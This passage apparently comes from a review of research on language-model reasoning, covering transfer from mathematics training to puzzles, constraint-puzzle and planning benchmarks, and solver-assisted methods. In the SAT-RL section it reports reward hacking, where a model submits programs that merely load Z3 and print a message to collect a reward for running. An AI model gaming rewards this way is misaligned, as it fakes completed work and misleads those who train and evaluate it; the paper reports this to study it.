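Each $\Delta R$ is an average relative gain, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 1. The reinforcement-learning model has an index of 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning. The copy that learned little mathematics has an index of 741.5, because its gain in mathematics, the denominator, is small. The numerator is the gain across four tests of other reasoning, and ACPBench contributes nearly nine-tenths of it for the reinforcement-learning model because the starting score on that test was low.

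Huan and colleagues applied the index to more than 20 open models. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better in this respect than models trained by imitation. The tests covered science, medicine, code, planning and conversation, but no logic puzzles.

### The order of subjects

Training on mathematics might give a model some benefit that appears only once it starts practising puzzles. To test this, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on puzzles. They found no benefit in the final puzzle scores. On knights and knaves, models scored 87.8% after training on both subjects and 88.1% after puzzle training alone. On Enigmata, they scored 18.5% and 20.2% respectively. Mathematics might still have helped the models learn faster, which final scores don't measure.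 These scores come from a separate evaluation with lower figures than the first one, so they can only be compared with each other.

The order of training on mathematics and science made a large difference. Training on mathematics first, then science, gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, each lower than the score from training on that subject alone.

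When the model was trained on three subjects in turn, the worst order was science, mathematics, and then knights and knaves. The model had just practised that puzzle, so forgetting can't explain its final puzzle score of only 63.8%. The earlier training must have made the puzzle harder to learn. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, as Cheng and colleagues saw in their own runs, so there is less to learn from comparing them.

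Training on all three subjects together avoided this problem and gave a score of 95.4% on knights and knaves, higher than the score from training on that puzzle alone. The science score was also slightly higher than with science alone, but the mathematics score was slightly lower. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that their mixture matched or beat training on single domains on most tests.

Li, Pan and colleagues got a less favourable result. Their base model's average on the two puzzle tests was 62.0% with puzzles alone, 55.2% with code added, and 49.7% with code and mathematics added. Its average across all subjects was still highest with the full mixture. The experiments used different puzzles and amounts of data, so they don't settle when mixing will help. But each shows that a mixture needs to include the puzzles to make a model better at them.

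### Does pretraining explain the pattern?

Cheng and colleagues suggest the same cause for the one-sided transfer as Yang, Wang and colleagues do. During pretraining, a model reads large amounts of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning can then bring out skills the model already has, and practice on almost any task with checked answers may be enough to do this. Logic puzzles are presumably much rarer in pretraining data, so the model has to learn more of the skill from the puzzles themselves.

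One way to look for existing skills is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is $p$, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues' 7B base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. Training had made correct answers more frequent without clearly extending the range of problems the model could solve. On zebra puzzles, however, the trained models could solve puzzles that seemed too hard for the base models.

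This fits the explanation, but not perfectly. On AIME, the 32B base model never caught up with its trained version, and the curves also changed with the sampling settings. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a 7B model only on constraint puzzles raised its pass@32 on a set of hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%, so training on another subject can do more than reinforce answers the model already gives often.

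In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use pretraining to explain why training on mathematics helps so little in other subjects. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Mathematics was one of the least useful domains for improving the others. For example, training on tables raised the score for predicting program behaviour by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0.

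They also looked at the direction in which each domain pushed the model's weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient for domain $i$ and $\eta$ is the size of a training step, a step on domain $i$ changes the loss on domain $j$ (the quantity that training tries to reduce) approximately as follows:

$$L_j(\theta-\eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta)-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$$

When the gradients for two domains point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on one domain also helps the other. Gradients for tables were aligned with those for science, logic and simulation. Gradients for mathematics and code were slightly opposed to those for almost every other domain, and most of all to each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned so much mathematics and code that further training improved only narrow skills.

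The alignments were all weak, however, with cosines mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. They also can't explain why transfer is one-sided. The product $g_i\cdot g_j$ is the same whichever domain comes first, so this approximation predicts the same effect from mathematics to logic as from logic to mathematics. The difference must come from something else, such as how close the model already is to a correct answer in each domain.

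The main weakness of the pretraining explanation is that none of these experiments varied how much of each subject the model saw in pretraining. Differences in difficulty between the tests could produce much the same pattern. The 4B model started at about 40% on MATH500 and 2% on Enigmata, and Cheng and colleagues found that even within mathematics, training on other domains raised scores more on easier tests. Their simulation problems also fit the explanation awkwardly, because they use Python programs and pretraining includes a great deal of Python. If the explanation is right, reading programs must do little to prepare a model for tracing their execution without running them.

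To test the effect of exposure directly, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a base model on many worked puzzles and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then give both the same reinforcement learning in mathematics. If the explanation is right, the first copy's puzzle score will rise more during the mathematics training. To rule out difficulty as the cause, the researchers would need puzzles and mathematics problems that the models initially solve equally often. They could also pretrain a model on very little mathematics and check whether practice on puzzles still improves its mathematics as easily.

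Experiments on other model families would also help. All the single-subject experiments described here used Qwen models, which learn a lot of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores, often strongly in Qwen models but much less in other families. The models were also small, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most of the single-subject runs used 1,000 to 12,000 problems. A larger model with more varied mathematics training might transfer more of its skill to puzzles.

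### When a model abandons a method that works

A model can stop using a method it has learned when a familiar task changes even slightly. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work backwards from a short program's output to inputs that would produce it. The prompt gives the output and the program's code, which is a function that turns one string of digits into another.

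Suppose the function replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 2413. The first input digit must be 2 or 7, the second 4 or 9, the third 1 or 6, and the fourth 3 or 8. Pang and Wang call this digit-by-digit reasoning derivation. In enumeration, the model instead guesses a whole string, runs it through the function and tries again if the output is wrong. Only 16 of the 10,000 four-digit strings work, so a random guess has a 1 in 625 chance of being right. With ten digits, the chance falls to about 1 in 9.8 million, so enumeration can work only on short problems.

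In training, the outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two inputs. On new functions of the same kind, it reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. Pang and Wang then made the task harder. When the model had to find more inputs, accuracy fell only slightly and stayed above 80%. The model used derivation less than half the time on the three harder tests: longer outputs, longer outputs with more inputs to find, and functions that changed the length of the string. Accuracy on the last of these was 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing strings until it ran out of space.

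The model had learned a sound method but didn't use it when the problem looked different. It hadn't exploited a fault in the verifier. Pang and Wang could predict from the model's internal activity which method it would use, before it had written anything about the function. This suggests that the model often settled on a method before analysing the problem.

Replacing half of the training problems with ones that had exactly one correct input improved the results. The new problems were less like the harder tests, which mostly required several inputs, and they weren't clearly more difficult, but they rewarded derivation more consistently. On the harder tests, the model used derivation almost twice as often and its accuracy improved substantially. Cutting the limit for each response from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also encouraged derivation, since it left less room for guessing.

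Pang and Wang explain this in terms of information. If there are $|Y|$ possible answers and $|Y^*|$ correct ones, the model has to gain

$$D=\log_2\frac{|Y|}{|Y^*|}$$

bits of information to find a correct answer. In the four-digit example, this is about 9.3 bits. Derivation gains about 2.3 bits with each digit, because it narrows ten options to two. A wrong guess eliminates only one string in 10,000. The reward depends only on the final answers, but attempts that use derivation succeed more often, so training can still favour the better method.

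This evidence comes from one artificial task, and a language model classified the methods. But it suggests another reason mathematics might fail to help with puzzles. A model may already have a method that would work on a puzzle and still not use it. The most useful extra training would then be whatever makes the right method succeed reliably, even if other training resembles the puzzle more. But choosing the right method wasn't enough. When three-quarters of the training problems had a single answer, the model used derivation even more often but was less accurate than with an equal mix, because it made more mistakes carrying out the steps.

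## How well do models solve constraint puzzles?

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. In a Sudoku, the variables are the empty cells, the domains are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeats in any row, column or box. Models have nearly mastered some of these puzzles, but their latest scores on others are much lower. A score can jump from 0% to 100% when a model is allowed to hand the search to another program.

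### What makes a constraint puzzle hard

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small example of a logic-grid puzzle, also known as a zebra puzzle. Three houses stand in a row. Each has an occupant with a name (Arnold, Eric or Peter), a drink (milk, tea or water) and a hobby (cooking, gardening or photography). That makes nine variables, one for each attribute of each house, and each variable has three possible values. No two houses share a value. There are six clues:

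1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric is the one who likes milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour to the left, which rules out house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker, Eric, is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1, so he is in house 2 with the water, which leaves Peter and the tea for house 1. The photographer can't be in house 1 either and must be Eric, so Peter is the gardener.

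There are $N!$ ways to distribute one attribute's values over $N$ houses, so a puzzle with $M$ attributes has

$$(N!)^M$$

candidate grids. The example has 216. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$.

This count overstates the difficulty when one deduction leads straight to the next. In the example, each clue narrowed the domains enough for another to take effect, a process called propagation, so no guessing was needed. A much larger puzzle can be just as straightforward if its clues propagate well.

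Lin and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty with Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. When propagation yields no more deductions, Z3 tries a value and continues. If this leads to a contradiction, it records a conflict and backtracks. The researchers ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only propagation, however many candidate grids it has. The number of conflicts is a better measure of search than the number of candidate grids, but it depends on which values Z3 tries, and it doesn't capture the effort of following a long chain of simple deductions without a mistake.

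### ZebraLogic, then and now

The ZebraLogic generator fills in a grid at random and lists the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one by one, as long as a solver confirms that the remaining clues still allow only one solution. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 in each of 25 sizes from two by two to six by six. A model gets credit only if the whole grid is correct.

These were some of the scores in early 2025, grouped by the number of candidate grids:

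| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Lin and colleagues called this fall the "curse of complexity". More attempts helped much only if someone could pick out the right one. When they sampled 128 answers from GPT-4o and used the answer key to choose the best, its overall score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%. Taking a majority vote instead raised it to only about 38%. On the largest puzzles, choosing with the answer key raised the score to only 7%.

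Longer reasoning helped more. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o. It used around 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its reasoning stopped getting longer on puzzles with more than about 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues thought the results suggested inherent limits in the models of the time.

Scores rose quickly after that. In September 2025, *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reported 89.3% for a chat model from the Chinese company Meituan. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic*, a leaderboard page, lists 97.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, 95.5% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking and 95.0% for Qwen3-235B Instruct. A score of 97.3% means 27 wrong answers. Even if all 27 were among the 200 largest puzzles, the model would have solved 86.5% of that group, more than double o1's rate. ZebraLogic is therefore saturated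 and no longer shows much difference between the best models.

Bigger puzzles could keep the test useful for a while. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) added 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes. The largest have about $10^{46}$ candidate grids.

### Sudoku and satisfiability

Scores on drawn grid puzzles are much lower. In March, *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, Light Up and puzzles that involve drawing a closed loop. The puzzles came from an online community whose members rarely post solutions, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. When models had to give the whole solution in one response, the best scores were 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.0% for GPT-5.2, both with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 0.3% with reasoning turned off.

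No model solved more than a third of the Sudoku puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved every Norinori, a puzzle about shading pairs of cells, but in each of three other kinds of puzzle, no model solved more than 6.7%. These figures are rough because there were only 15 puzzles of each kind. Models had to enter their answers as mouse clicks at grid coordinates, so some failures may come from the interface.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the same month. It tested models on six families of grid puzzles that depend on properties of the whole grid, such as whether a loop closes or a region is connected. Frontier models solved fewer than a quarter of the hard instances. A zebra clue usually links two facts, whereas in a loop puzzle a single wrong line can break the loop on the far side of the grid. That may explain part of the gap in performance between zebra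 puzzles and these grid puzzles, but it doesn't explain the Sudoku result, because Sudoku's rules apply only within a row, column or box.

Much stronger models have appeared since March. *SAT-RL*, published in October, provides more recent but less direct evidence from testing newer models on Enigmata. On its grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna 81.4%. Of these 539 puzzles, 120 are sudokus and 60 are magic squares. The original verifier for magic squares rejected correct answers with negative entries, so the true scores could be somewhat higher.

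In a satisfiability problem, every variable is either true or false, and the question is whether any assignment meets all the constraints. Suppose at least one of Ann and Ben must come to dinner, neither will come without the other, and they can't both come. The first two constraints together require both guests and the third forbids it, so no assignment works. A single working assignment proves that a set of constraints can be met, but proving that it can't be met requires ruling out every assignment.

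SATBench contains 2,100 such problems. A program generates a logical formula, and a language model turns each part of it into an everyday condition. On the 525 problems that *SAT-RL* set aside for testing, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so Haiku's result is close to chance. The two stronger models come close to saturating SATBench at its present difficulty.

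### Leaving the search to a solver

A solver such as Z3 can complete a zebra puzzle or a Sudoku almost instantly, but it can't read a puzzle in ordinary English. Several methods divide the work accordingly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-of-Thought*, did so in four steps:

1. The model translates each rule of the puzzle into a statement in a logic programming language, after seeing examples of translated rules from other puzzles.
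2. It translates the starting grid in the same way, so that an 8 in the top left corner becomes `pos(1,1,8)`.
3. A solver called Clingo searches for a grid that satisfies all the statements.
4. A short program converts the result back into an ordinary grid.

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 attempted 200 puzzles each of Sudoku, Hitori (blacking out repeated numbers) and Fillomino (dividing a grid into regions of given sizes). Neither model solved any when asked directly. With the solver, GPT-4o-mini solved all 600, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 99% of the Sudokus, all the Hitoris and 91% of the Fillominos. Neither is a reasoning model, so a current model would gain less from the solver than they did.

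All the errors that Li and colleagues examined occurred in the second step. In one Sudoku, the bottom row ended with a 5 and a 9, and the model placed both digits one column too far to the left. Clingo then searched correctly, but the misplaced digits had changed the puzzle.

Skaisgiris and colleagues use the solver to catch mistakes of this kind. Their model translates each clue of a zebra puzzle into a function call, and the solver counts the solutions, of which there should be exactly one. If there are none, the translation is too strict, and if there are several, it is too loose. The model is told which problem occurred and revises its translation. A wrong translation can still pass if it has exactly one solution.

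The method worked well for some models and badly for others. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 52.7% of the ZebraLogic puzzles directly, 82.6% with the solver, and 84.9% with the solver and its feedback, so most of the gain came from the solver's search. Its score on the largest puzzles rose from 0% to 51.5%. The instruct version of the same model did no better with the solver and feedback (65.7%) than directly (66.1%), and the version that reasons at length fell from 27.5% to 10.3%. All of them had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, which is tight for a model that reasons before it writes the function calls.

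### Learning to use a solver

Neither method changes the model's weights. *SAT-RL* instead trains a model to write solver programs and improve them over several turns. In the first stage, the model imitates 1,260 worked examples that a program built from templates. In one example, the task is to count the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of four and six. The solver program searches for whole numbers that satisfy $4x + 6y = 50$ and finds four pairs.

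The second stage is reinforcement learning on 1,575 SATBench problems. The model writes a program, sees its output or error message, and can try again before answering. Each attempt can earn four rewards:

- 0.1 for an answer in the required format
- 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer
- 0.1 for a final program that runs and uses the required solver, which the trainer picks at random from five
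- 1 for a program whose formula is logically equivalent to the original

The penalty makes a blind guess between yes and no score worse on average than admitting ignorance. For the last reward, Z3 searches for an assignment that gives the model's formula and the original different truth values. If it finds none, the formulas are equivalent. This checks the translation as a whole but not the individual steps of the model's reasoning.

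Qwen3.5-9B began at 14.1%, mostly because fewer than a fifth of its responses contained an answer the grader could read. It reached 70.0% after the first stage of training and 97.2% after the second. A version trained with ordinary code execution, without the first stage or the rewards for using solvers faithfully, reached 83.5%.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the first stage, accuracy was 54.9%, little better than guessing. Without the equivalence reward, it was 91.2%, and the model learned to submit programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for running. This reward hacking shows why whether a program runs is a poor measure of whether its translation is correct. Even with the full method, only 94.0% of the formulas were equivalent to the originals, so some of the correct answers must have come from wrong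 formulas. A wrong formula can easily give the right answer when there are only two possible answers.

The trained model also improved on Enigmata, from 33.9% to 59.9%, although it wasn't trained on any of those puzzles. The version with ordinary code execution reached 47.9%. Skill in using solvers therefore carried over to unfamiliar puzzles, but the score doesn't measure how much the model itself got better at searching.

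### Scoring each deduction

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver, Z3, only during training. The model first restates the clues in a formal language. It then alternates between explaining a step in words and writing it formally, and finally gives its answer. If the restated clues have exactly one solution, Z3 checks every formal step against them.

A step earns credit if it is valid and novel. It is valid if it follows from the clues and the puzzle's basic rules. It is novel if it adds something to the earlier steps and doesn't just repeat a clue. In the three-house puzzle, "milk is in house 3" is novel the first time. After that, "milk is not in house 1" is valid but adds nothing, "Eric drinks milk" repeats a clue, and "Eric is in house 1" is a contradiction.

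The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{process}}$$

$$r_{\text{process}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistent}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contradiction}}$$

Here $r_{\text{consistent}}$ measures whether the steps are compatible with the final answer. The base reward gives 0.60 for a correct answer and up to 0.25 for readable output in the right format. A correct answer with full marks for its steps earns 1.55, and a wrong one with the same marks earns 0.60. A correct answer with no credit for its steps can still earn 0.85, so getting the puzzle right remains the main goal.

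Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and tested them on 700 others. They compared their method with training that rewarded only readable output and correct answers. For the untrained models and those trained without step rewards, the table gives the better result from two prompt formats.

| Model | Untrained | Trained without step rewards | Trained with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
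| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

For the three larger models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training, and the step rewards added six or seven points. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit.

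Without the credit for novelty, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 61.4%, lower than with no step rewards. It also took an average of 35 steps on the puzzles it solved, compared with 22 under the full method. If a checker tests only whether steps are valid, a model can easily satisfy it by repeating itself.

This method addresses correct answers that rest on unsound steps, but Z3 checks the steps against the model's own version of the clues. If the model misreads a clue and its version still has exactly one solution, the method will reward sound reasoning about the wrong puzzle. Only the reward for a correct final answer then guards against the misreading.

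### What a score means when the model can run code

GPT-4o-mini's Sudoku score rose from 0% to 100% with a solver because the model only had to copy 81 cells and translate three rules, not because it got better at Sudoku. When a model reasons in text, its score depends on search, on keeping track of the grid, and on how many tokens it may use, whereas with a solver the score depends on whether the model states the problem correctly.

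Waugh gave models a tool that checks the rules and reports violations, such as two shaded cells touching, but the models still had to find the solution. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% in a single response and 56.0% with the checker, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Some runs lasted hours, and timeouts and other technical faults affected more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's runs, so the exact size of its gain is uncertain. Still, much of GPT-5.2's difficulty seems to have been in noticing its own mistakes and keeping an accurate record of the board.

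Which of these conditions to use depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a puzzle solved should allow the solver, and someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long search should forbid it. Scores under different conditions shouldn't be ranked together. The conditions also change what makes a puzzle hard. Going from three houses to six makes a puzzle much harder for a model that reasons in text, but only slightly harder for a solver. To challenge a model that has a solver, a designer would do better to make the wording harder, with requirements that are vague, scattered or in conflict.

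### From puzzles to power grids

Practical constraint problems often have those features, and many also involve heavy arithmetic. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on optimal power flow, the problem of meeting the demand on an electricity grid at the lowest cost. The model reads a description of the grid and must choose the output of every generator and the voltage at every connection point, all within given limits. At each point, the laws of physics also require the power supplied to match the demand and the flow through the lines.

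Models met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, almost regardless of their size or whether they were reasoning models. Before training, they kept to the generator and voltage limits at least 98% of the time, which takes little more than choosing a number from a range in the prompt, but met the power-balance constraints only 0.1% to 12% of the time. Power-balance constraints make up about 40% of the checks, so a model that did no physics at all would score around 60%. The score leaves out responses that a program couldn't read.

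Reinforcement learning that rewarded models for the share of constraints met had mixed effects. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of balance constraints met from 10.6% to 24.6% on a grid with 30 connection points, but lowered it from 3.9% to 1.4% on a grid with 14. The reward may be part of the problem, since a model could already get more than half of it by meeting the easy limits.

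Skill at constraint puzzles may still have practical value. Bernier and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and no tools, and they acknowledge that this tests calculation as well as reasoning. Engineers solve the equations in the study with numerical software, because each round of the calculation depends on the one before and small errors grow. The study also didn't train any model on puzzles or compare puzzle scores with grid scores, so it can't show whether the skill carries over.

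*ALE-Bench* (2025) is closer to how people handle such problems. The model writes a program to solve tasks such as planning delivery routes, scheduling crews, managing factory production and balancing power grids. The tasks come from 40 past programming contests and have no known exact solution. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page, a model submits programs repeatedly within a time limit, gets their scores, and receives a final rating like those used in chess. Models from mid-2025 did very well on some problems but were less consistent than human contestants.

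### Puzzles with no top score

A graded score can still separate models after all of them have learned to solve the puzzle. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) uses a computer game in which the player programs a machine made of twelve processors. Each processor can store two numbers and 15 lines of code, so even multiplication takes some planning. The game scores a working program on how many cycles it takes to run, how many processors it uses and how many instructions it contains. Lower is better for all three, but improving one often makes another worse.

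Players have competed on these scores for about ten years and keep a public record of the best programs. Wincon counted a model's program as a new trade-off if no recorded program equalled or beat it on all three scores. Suppose the record holds one program with 100 cycles, 5 processors and 20 instructions, and another with 80, 6 and 30. A program with 90, 6 and 25 would count, although it isn't the best on any single score. If it had 30 instructions instead of 25, it would not count, because the second recorded program takes fewer cycles and has the same number of processors and instructions.

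In November 2026, 16 models each made one timed attempt at 55 puzzles, without access to the players' record. They found 133 new trade-offs on 18 of the puzzles, including three that set outright speed records. Each program had to pass 100,000 tests.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Puzzles with a new trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 8 |
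| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 | 2 |

These six models solved similar numbers of puzzles but differed more in how many puzzles they found a new trade-off for. The two measures also rank the models differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved one more puzzle than Claude Fable 5.1 but improved on the record in far fewer. The top two models are hard to rank because Opus 5.5 found 72 new trade-offs to GPT-6 Astra's 32, but GPT-6 Astra came slightly closer to the players' records on average.

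New trade-offs are easier to find where players have searched less. Players have competed for the fewest cycles for ten years but may have left many combinations of the three scores unexplored, which would explain why only three of the 133 were speed records. Within days of seeing the models' programs, players had improved on most of them.

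## How well do models plan a sequence of moves?

The order of moves matters in planning, unlike in Sudoku, where only the finished grid counts. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. The best models now write valid plans with hundreds of steps, and on one large test a model solved more problems than specialised planning programs did. Models are weaker at finding the shortest plan, and most tests leave out the conflicts and missing information found in practical planning.

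### A problem with three blocks

In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds X |
| Put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | the hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |
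| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds X; nothing is on Y |

Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model might begin with the second half of the goal: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A verifier replays this plan one action at a time. It accepts the first two actions but stops at the third and rejects the plan, because C is still on A, even though B is already on C, as the goal requires. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), like much of this research, uses a verifier called VAL, which checks the preconditions of every action and then the goal.

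The shortest plan takes six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. A ten-action plan is just as valid. It clears A and stacks it on B straight away, then has to take A off again to move B.

Finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy at any size. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, so no block moves more than twice. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, because the solver has to work out which blocks don't need to be put on the table first. A test that requires the shortest plan therefore measures a different ability from one that accepts any valid plan.

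### Blocks under other names

Training data includes a lot of text about stacking blocks, so a model's correct plan may partly come from memory. The planning benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of block stacking but changes the names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The six-step plan reads: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B.

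A planning program solves both versions equally well because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. A model that relies on remembered plans, or on the everyday meaning of "stack", should do worse on the disguised version. But misleading words also make the rules harder to follow, so the drop in score doesn't measure memory alone. Other versions use random strings, which at least don't mislead.

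In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names, and a version trained to follow instructions solved 7. The best ordinary chat model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) solved 62.6% of Blocksworld problems with the usual names, but such models still did poorly when the names were disguised. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did clearly better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) objected that o1 was expensive to run and offered no guarantee that its plans were valid. They added an external verifier, which provided that guarantee and improved performance.

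PlanBench is now close to saturation. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them disguised. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but as part of a system built around PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, it reached 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth.

Small models still struggle with planning. Li and colleagues found that on PlanBench, Qwen3-8B failed to notice many of its own unsound steps and rarely tried an alternative plan.

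### Models against planning programs

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can each be solved in 16 steps or fewer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on much harder problems, with 45 newly generated for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked the result.

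For comparison, they ran three classical planners, programs that search for a plan using only the formal rules. Two, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks at the competition. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Model or planner | Solved, usual names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
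| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on the choice of domains. In two of them, making sandwiches for children with allergies and collecting spanners to tighten nuts, it solved 89 of 90 problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. Once a model has found the pattern, a larger problem makes the plan longer but not much harder to find.

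The same thing may explain a more lopsided result in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026). GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of its Blocksworld problems, while the planner Fast Downward solved 13 within a five-minute limit. The researchers had picked these problems to be hard for classical planners, so the result isn't a general ranking. A model can also start by putting every block on the table, a strategy Corrêa and colleagues often saw in Gemini's reasoning. A general-purpose planner has no such domain-specific strategy.

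Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with the random names, though it wrote much longer chains of thought. In four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, it regularly identified the original domain from the structure of the rules. It lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised. If its score depended on remembering the domains, it should have lost more in the second group.

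The planners still need far less computing power. They typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips. According to Corrêa and colleagues, planners also have a decisive advantage in finding a shortest plan.

Newer models haven't completely closed that gap. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026) asked seven models for the shortest complete plan in a single response, without tools. OpenAI's Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 100% for execution, but their plans had average gaps of 8.3, 9.7 and 13.0 moves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 98.2% for execution, with a gap of 30.5 moves.

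### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about planning concerns an earlier generation of models. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger:

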